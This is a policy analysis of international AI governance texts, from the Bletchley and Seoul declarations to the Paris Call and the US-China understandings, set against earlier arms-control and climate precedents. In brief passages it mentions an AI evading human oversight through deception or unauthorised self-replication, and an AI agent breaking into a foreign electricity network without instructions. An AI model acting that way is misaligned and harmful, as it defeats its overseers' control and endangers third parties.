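Many governments have not filed their returns. In the early 2010s about 70 of some 165 parties filed each year, a little over 40 percent, and the share rose only to slightly above half in the early 2020s. This is a poor record, since a country without relevant laboratories can meet the duty by ticking a few boxes. Most of the reasons are probably mundane, such as a ministry having too few staff. An AI agreement that depends on regular reports from a hundred governments could have similar gaps, though it could manage without most of those reports if the few states with frontier developers reported reliably.

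Even reliable filing would not have been enough, because nobody checks the returns. The Soviet Union took part from the beginning while running a very large secret weapons programme. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in its return for 1992, after the government had changed and President Yeltsin had admitted it.

The convention's supporters kept asking for binding verification even with the returns in place. In 1991 the parties asked experts to study possible methods, and in 1994 they opened negotiations on a legally binding protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and allowed visits and investigations. The chairman circulated a full draft in March 2001. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft that July. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that they would expose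 the secrets of drug companies and defensive research.

American officials objected to the protocol itself and did not claim that the annual returns made it unnecessary. They would presumably have objected even without the returns. The returns were therefore not a substitute for the protocol, though they did not lead to a treaty either. Governments could raise nearly the same objections to inspecting AI developers, whose computers also serve harmless purposes and hold valuable secrets.

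The parties also agreed in 1986 that any of them could call a meeting to discuss a suspected problem. Cuba used this procedure in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, and Russia used it in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine. The parties met both times but reached no agreed conclusion, because the procedure includes no arbiter. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise fulfill a duty to "convene" when AI crosses a threshold and still not agree on a conclusion.

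### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that any measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles required hardly any change to governments' plans, which is presumably why the United States and Russia could both accept them.

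The principles didn't satisfy the governments that wanted a treaty. In December 2023, 152 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the urgent need to address these weapons, and four voted against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting the talks at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November.

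The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is unusually exact about the wording:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.
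- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, the usual sign that somebody objects.
- On Friday afternoon, the text on the screen proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- By about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

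Løvold reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and that its delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The word alone may matter less than either side thought. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, and the Assembly could vote, whereas governments in Geneva left open whether the instrument would be binding and kept the consensus rule.

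The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive, praising a "significant achievement" while conceding that one could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Her praise has some basis, since in 2023 the convention's members asked their experts only to formulate "elements" of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself by 2028. At that pace, though, the weapons may be in wide use before any rules exist.

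As with biological weapons, the evidence suggests that the 2019 principles did not take a treaty's place. Support for a treaty grew after they were adopted, and the states that blocked one in 2026 had opposed binding rules all along. The new mandate is more likely than the principles to substitute for a treaty, because it gives governments that might have started talks elsewhere a reason to wait until 2028.

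### From Copenhagen to Paris

Climate is a mixed case, because a treaty did follow. Governments had aimed to agree on the next stage of climate policy at a conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, and the European Union and many small island states wanted a treaty with binding targets. The United States would not accept binding cuts unless China did, and China and India refused. In the last hours of the conference, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. Several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected, so the conference only "took note" of the accord rather than adopting it.

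The Accord contained more than the other statements in this section, even though it looked like a failure. The leaders recognised the view that warming should stay below 2°C. Governments would choose their own targets or actions for 2020 and submit them by 31 January 2010. Rich countries set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. Developing countries accepted some international discussion of what they reported, which China in particular had resisted.

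In 2010 governments wrote most of the Copenhagen Accord into formal decisions of the UN climate convention. A year later, in Durban, they agreed to negotiate a text "with legal force" by 2015, and they met that deadline with the Paris Agreement. In it they kept the Accord's central idea that each country sets its own target.

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but its legal duties are mainly procedural. Each party "shall" prepare a national target, submit a new one every five years and report on its progress. No party has a legal duty to meet its target. The wording of these duties mattered so much that officials delayed the agreement's adoption to correct one verb. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts, but the United States insisted on "should" because it did not want a new legal duty to cut emissions.

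Dimitrov lists the Copenhagen Accord alongside the forest forum as an empty institution. That seems too harsh, given how much of the Accord reappeared in the Paris Agreement six years later. However, the Accord also established that targets would be voluntary, and governments never seriously returned to the binding targets the European Union had wanted. The Accord was therefore probably a step toward the Paris Agreement, but it may also have been a substitute for a stricter treaty.

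The stricter agreement was probably out of reach anyway. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had binding targets, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada, on course to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

An AI agreement on the Paris model would require governments to report and meet, but let each choose its own limits. This could work for notification, but it would work badly for a duty to restrain AI research at a certain milestone, because a government could set its milestone beyond anything its developers were likely to reach.

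### Is some cooperation better than none?

Defenders of weak statements usually reply that the treaty was not available, so the fair comparison is with having no text at all. The history mostly supports the first claim, because in every case here at least one state whose consent the treaty needed was refusing it for reasons unrelated to the statement. In that situation, a statement is worth signing even if its benefit is small.

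Tran makes a good case that the South China Sea declaration had such a benefit. China had previously insisted on dealing with each claimant separately, which gave it the most advantage from its size. By signing, it accepted talks with ASEAN as a group. Emmers, despite the criticism, also thought the declaration was a step in the right direction. The returns on biological weapons give governments and researchers information about laboratories that many countries would not otherwise publish. These benefits are modest, and neither text stopped the conduct that worried people most.

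Some statements may also leave the weaker side worse off than no text would. Aries Arugay, an analyst whom Cepeda interviewed, warned that a weak code could constrain the Philippines and other claimants without meaningfully restricting China. Careful governments tend to follow a vague rule even where a determined one would read it in its own favour. If only the more cautious AI states took a vague promise of restraint seriously, they would slow down and the others could overtake them.

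The defenders' comparison also leaves out the option of negotiating elsewhere. After the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, and they signed one in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after another deadlock, which led to a treaty in 2008. In both cases governments got a treaty because they stopped requiring consensus. Løvold wants supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to follow this example.

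### Which signs were missing

| Statement | Dated mandate | Numbers | Checking | Signatures that matter | Wording reused in binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Principles, 1992 | No | No | No | Yes | No, only in the non-binding text of 2007 |
| South China Sea declaration, 2002 | A code promised, no date | No | No | Yes | Not yet; it is the agreed basis for the code |
| Biological weapons returns, 1986 | No | Few, mainly a yearly deadline | No | Yes | No; the protocol that would have made declarations binding failed |
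| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Further talks, none on a treaty | No | No | Yes | No |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | No; Durban supplied one in 2011 | Yes | Some | Yes, though the conference only "took note" | Yes |

The Copenhagen Accord was the only one with substantial numbers and any agreed checking, and the only one followed by a treaty. This fits the signs, but one case is weak support, especially since the Vienna Document had both and never became a treaty.

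None of the five had a mandate with a deadline when governments adopted them. Later history suggests that a deadline helps only if governments also agree on what they are trying to produce. Durban's deadline worked because everyone had accepted that the result would have some legal force. The South China Sea negotiators have missed two deadlines and still disagree about whether the code should be binding. The 2028 date for autonomous weapons has the same weakness, since governments haven't agreed on what to produce by then.

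The leading states signed all five statements because the others had removed terms the leading states disliked, such as a ban on building on reefs or a binding emissions target. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties are strict, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. States staying out would be an even bigger problem for a treaty on automated AI research, because those most likely to do so are the ones closest to the milestone.

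## What the AI summit declarations commit governments to

The United States and China, the two states closest to automating AI research, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, the first international declaration on frontier AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as represented at the November 2023 summit. The participants warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

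The governments promised far less than the warning might suggest, and they could have kept their promises by sending a delegation to the next summit. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and to act "as appropriate". Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ from country to country.

The Bletchley Declaration suggests that countries might sort AI risks into categories according to their own circumstances and laws. This is the closest it comes to thresholds, which it does not mention. Six months later, ministers set a more ambitious goal.

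### The pledge made at Seoul

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a general declaration, with an annex on safety research. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. In their statement, the ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without mitigation. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

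This is a very cautious promise. The ministers said they planned to collaborate and hoped this would lead to proposals for consideration. They did not say they would adopt a threshold, or even propose one. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described the same passage as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". A voter who read only the press release would have thought that governments had promised much more.

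Still, the pledge had a due date, and the ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose a severe risk: helping non-state groups build chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or by replicating without permission. They did not mention automating AI research. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia made firmer promises at the same summit. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how it would check whether a model had reached one. If it could not keep the risks below a threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

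That last promise is a triggered duty to restrain, much like Clause C in the invented examples earlier, but it has no inspection panel. Each company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. The companies also called the commitments voluntary and said their approaches might change, in which case they would publish their reasons.

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said the two sets of promises complemented each other. Companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would work together to determine the point at which risks become severe. If both had kept their promises, governments would have had a common standard for judging whether a company's limits were strict enough.

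### What governments brought to Paris

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, when the ministers' thresholds were due, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *AI risk thresholds*. The paper urged governments to agree on rough interim thresholds and improve them later, as regulators of radiation and food safety had done when they had little data and relied on expert judgement. Its proposed thresholds combined a limit on training compute with specific capabilities, including a model's ability to alter and improve its own code. Including that capability would have brought the international thresholds much closer to an AI research automation milestone than the ministers' two examples did.

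Governments did not take up the proposal. The summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) covers digital divides, energy, jobs and AI in the public interest. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". They set no thresholds and did not say what had happened to the proposals.

Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement, along with the European Union and the African Union. ThePrint reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government objected that the statement was unclear about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. A stronger text might therefore have persuaded the United Kingdom to sign, but probably not the United States.

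The UK's AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, continued the work on thresholds in a side meeting with AI developers, researchers, and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion. American aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate a similar figure for AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses, and have caused few recorded accidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

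The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?" This is the central question for a triggered agreement, and governments had no answer nine months after Seoul.

### What the experts agreed on

The OECD had also helped run a survey on thresholds in the autumn of 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. Of the 379 experts invited, most of them from the OECD's network, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

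| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | +1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | +1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | +1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The Seoul commitments allowed something close to the option least popular with the experts, in which companies alone set the thresholds. The companies promised to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but the final choice was theirs.

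Most experts supported notification, one of the three duties a trigger can set off, agreeing that a company should report when a model crosses a threshold. They did not agree on what else the company should do. There was no consensus on restraint, and one of the most divisive of the 98 statements was that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses. Private-sector experts were less supportive even of notification, giving an average score of 0.5 to the idea that companies should notify an independent public body, compared with 1.33 among other experts.

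As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, the survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so it may have made them look more popular than they are. Only 116 people finished it. The respondents were also specialists, and their support for enforceable thresholds is weak evidence that governments would accept them.

### What the companies brought

The companies did better than the governments, at least on paper. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety frameworks by around the time of the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, right on the deadline. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. More organisations had joined the commitments by then, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*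 (2024).

The promise to publish frameworks by a set date led to a good number of them, but it is harder to say whether it changed anyone's behaviour. The leading developers had started writing theirs before they signed, and a company that expects regulation has its own reasons to draft the rules first. The companies that started later are better evidence that the deadline mattered.

Some of the frameworks cover the automation of AI research. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated fully automated AI research as a "critical" capability. One test was whether AI had produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. No government has published a trigger this specific in an international text.

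But OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is reasonable for a company, since stopping alone might only let a less careful developer take the lead. It also makes the promise weakest in a close race, when it would matter most. Companies cannot easily solve this problem themselves, which is one of the better arguments for an agreement between governments.

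The smaller promises have also caused disputes. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to report publicly what their models can do and where they fall short. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That August, about sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google denied this, and nobody had the authority to settle the question.

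### New Delhi

The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, attracted the most support. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements when the declaration came out. The list later published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for agriculture. It includes the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia.

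The declaration is also the weakest of the summit texts. It is fairly short, yet it contains the word "voluntary" ten times. On safety, the participants recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures and "appropriate policy frameworks". Mostly they "take note" of various platforms and guidelines, which commits nobody to using them. The text contains nothing about thresholds, severe risks or loss of control.

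The American delegation had warned against centralised global control of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. Thresholds had little chance of being agreed, given that position and the host's main interest in spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. The Seoul pledge was by then a year overdue, and the governments that had made it apparently let it lapse without explanation.

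### Thresholds return in September

Events outside the summits revived the idea. In September 2026, researchers at AI companies were publicly warning that development was moving too fast. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told a news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). Five days later, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

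The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked the members of the United Nations for an institution that would convene states, set standards and enable verification.

The Seoul ministers set a date for proposing thresholds but did not say what should happen when a model crossed one. The September leaders said that states should meet when that happens, without setting a deadline for defining the thresholds. A text with both the deadline and the call to meet would contain much of what a trigger clause needs, though someone would still have to choose a measurement and an arbiter.

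Asking for an institution also goes further toward delegation than any of the summits had. Asking was easier for the signatories because few of them have a frontier developer to restrain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. But the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20.

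### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed.

Official pages disagree about who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day itself, names six countries and ten companies, and says that the list is still open. The most recent list is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November:

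- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) call for urgent results on "verification", a word missing from the Canadian version. Differences like these would be a serious problem in a treaty, where the parties have to agree on one authentic text.

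In the most novel promise, developers committed to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". None of the earlier summit texts mentioned internal use. This matters for AI research automation because a company would probably use a system that automates research on its own work long before selling it, so rules that apply only at release would come too late.

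The developers promised to be able to shut a model down but did not say when they would do it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually switch it off already, so the promise may require little change. However, building a reliable way to stop thousands of agents at once could take considerable work.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows some testing can read this as permission to continue as before, while one that allows none can say that testing is not appropriate.

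The signatories began by saying they were committed to information sharing and early warning. In the details, they only recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and "precursor signals" of harm, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No one currently has to report anything by any particular time. If the signatories built a cooperation mechanism, it could become a duty to notify, since a model's first signs of automating AI research might well count as a precursor signal.

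In the Paris Call, governments also promised to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Publishing results this way could be quite useful because it would let outsiders compare models tested in different countries. None of the commitments in the Paris Call has a deadline.

The signatories of the Paris Call listed the September call among the efforts they were building on, but they left out its clause about convening states and did not mention thresholds. France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which signed the Paris Call after staying out of the September one, may have wanted a text without that clause. Or perhaps nobody raised the clause, since the meeting was mainly about what companies should do.

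Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, had criticised the Paris Call as weak. Stanciuc also pointed out that the call sets no shared risk limits. Without them, if two companies found the same dangerous capability, one could stop and the other carry on, and both could say they had kept their commitments.

Macron argued for the Paris Call on the grounds that AI poses real risks to collective security, that everyone has to act together, and that all the participants had made commitments on independent evaluation, alerts and developer responsibility. The signatories also argued that no state or company can manage these risks alone. In the signatories' favour, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers nearest to automating AI research, signed a promise about internal use. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did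 not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

The next step may come through the G20. After the Paris meeting, the UK government wanted to bring international norms for AI to the group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He cannot oblige governments to negotiate one, and they had just missed his 2026 deadline for rules on autonomous weapons.

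### The scales and the signs

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Low; governments "resolve" to cooperate | Low | None | None |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Low; a plan and an ambition | Low, apart from the due date | None | Proposals due by February 2025 |
| Seoul companies, 2024 | Firm wording, but voluntary | Moderate | Very little; companies judge themselves | Each company sets its own |
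| Paris summit, 2025 | Low | Low | None | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Very low; governments mostly "take note" | Low | None | None |
| September call, 2026 | A request to others | Low | None yet; an institution proposed | Mentioned but undefined |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Higher in places, with many qualifications | Low to moderate | A little, to national authorities and outside evaluators | None |

The AI summit declarations have not become steadily stricter, because governments have written a new text each time, usually with a different host and different signatories, and are not obliged to build on the previous one. The European rules on military exercises stayed the same or became stricter with each revision because governments were amending one text.

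These texts mostly lack the five signs. None contains a dated mandate to negotiate an agreement. The Seoul ministers came closest by setting a date for proposals, but they missed it. None of the texts sets a numerical threshold. Nobody checks whether the governments have done what they said they would, although outsiders can compare the companies' conduct with their published frameworks.

The United States and China both supported the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which contain no thresholds. The United States, but not China, signed the Seoul pledge to work on thresholds, and neither signed the September call. With so few texts, this pattern could be a coincidence, and American policy changed a great deal when a new administration took office in January 2025. The pattern is still discouraging, because it is what we would expect if the leading states were willing to sign almost any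 text except one that might one day require them to stop.

The fifth sign, reuse in binding law, is more encouraging, but the law is domestic. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for identifying catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to define tiers of risk and decide in advance which risks they will not accept. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

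These rules closely resemble what the companies promised in Seoul. It is hard to know how much the Seoul promises influenced them, since lawmakers could also have copied the frameworks that some companies had already published. The AI Act's compute threshold certainly did not come from Seoul, because European governments gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. Both the Californian law and the European code let each company choose most of its thresholds. Lawmakers have therefore made the companies' Seoul commitments at least partly enforceable, but the common thresholds that ministers meant to propose still do not exist.

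## The US–China statements on human control and AI incidents

The United States and China have also made promises about AI directly to each other. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry published almost the same sentence. Both governments also said they should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently.

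Biden and Xi signed nothing, so the only evidence of what they agreed is the overlap between the two governments' accounts. Governments usually describe such meetings in their own words and stress what suits them. Here the wording matches so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated the sentence in advance.

### What the Lima sentence covers

The two governments took about a year to agree on the Lima sentence. In November 2023, in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to begin government talks on AI, and officials held one session in Geneva the following May. That same month Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons that the United States, Britain and France had already made. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It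 still accepted the Lima sentence four months later, which suggests that it gave up little by doing so.

The three Western governments had promised more in 2022, when they said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a leader decides only after satellites and radars pick up a signal, software classifies it, officers judge whether it is an attack, and planners prepare a list of responses. A government could automate all of those earlier steps and still comply with the Lima sentence.

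A false alarm in 1983 shows why the earlier steps matter. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. If software had made that assessment and got it wrong, a human leader would still have controlled the decision, but based on a report that no person had questioned.

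Biden and Xi also left "human control" undefined, so an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is arguably in control. Neither government can check what the other does, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most secret systems and satellites can't detect a software update. The two leaders didn't say what would happen if either side broke the promise.

The statement was probably shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since the United States had already made a broader promise and there is no public sign that China planned to automate a launch. It still had some value because it was the two countries' first joint statement on the subject and gave later negotiators an agreed sentence to extend.

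Congress put a similar principle into law five weeks after Lima. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed that December, it declared as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration carries no penalty. A stricter bill, introduced by members of both parties in April 2023, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. That bill came nineteen months before Lima, so American lawmakers evidently did not get the idea from Biden and Xi. No comparable Chinese law is publicly known.

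### An "SI" dialogue and an AI dialogue

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is the argument that taking part produces information. According to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026), American officials had also considered a new communication channel after Anthropic warned about the cyber risks of its Mythos model. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

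The accounts from Lima had matched, but those of the Beijing summit did not. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) found that both governments claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it, with Washington advertising a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu called this "a mutually useful ambiguity".

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept US chip export controls out of the discussion. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the exchanges as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) and placed them within wider trade consultations.

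Trump seemed less interested. On the morning of 24 September, before a day of meetings with Xi in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote the next day in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), within hours.

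| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Alerts | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

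"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Most researchers use the word for systems far more capable than any human, and by that definition there would be nothing to report through the channel yet. The difference is harmless as long as both governments know that "SI" means AI. But a later US administration could read the American text literally and conclude that it did not cover an accident with an ordinary model, while China still expected a call.

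### What should set off an alert

The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to a trigger for AI, since one is supposed to contact the other after an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

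In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the two countries made no commitment to slow AI development.

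The sort of misunderstanding Bessent had in mind could arise if an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese electricity supplier's network without being told to. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick warning that the agent was out of control, with details of how to block it, would help both countries, so the American government would have good reason to send one.

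A government has much less reason to send an alert when one of its companies automates AI research. Nothing has gone wrong, at least from the company's point of view, so the event may not count as an "incident." A rival would also learn from the alert that it had fallen behind. In EconoTimes' account, Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, which would allow warnings but not require them. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents was more exact, because it listed the events that required notice. A similar list for AI would have to name the automation of AI research separately.

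### Three versions of the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
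- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These versions lead to different results if an admiral orders a blockade and then lets software choose which ships to fire on. This complies with the third version, because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the first. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether sinking one ship is a "major" action.

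In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks and said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said much the same in Washington in September. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xinhua did not mention military operations, so the Chinese account does not settle which version is right. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported more than a week after the meeting that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

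Neither government has published a joint text. A court deciding whether the two leaders had bound themselves would have less evidence than in the Aegean case, where it could at least interpret a communiqué. So far, the understanding consists of televised remarks by the US Treasury secretary, whose department does not command military forces. In the same month, American diplomats in Geneva helped block a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the administration probably did not mean the Shenzhen understanding as a step toward such a mandate.

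### Wider and vaguer

The statements have widened in scope, from the use of nuclear weapons in 2024 to AI incidents and then to major military operations in 2026, but they have become less precise. A decision to use nuclear weapons is easy to recognise and very few people can make it, whereas armed forces constantly make decisions that one officer would call major and another would not. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because someone who only watches a screen is involved without being in control.

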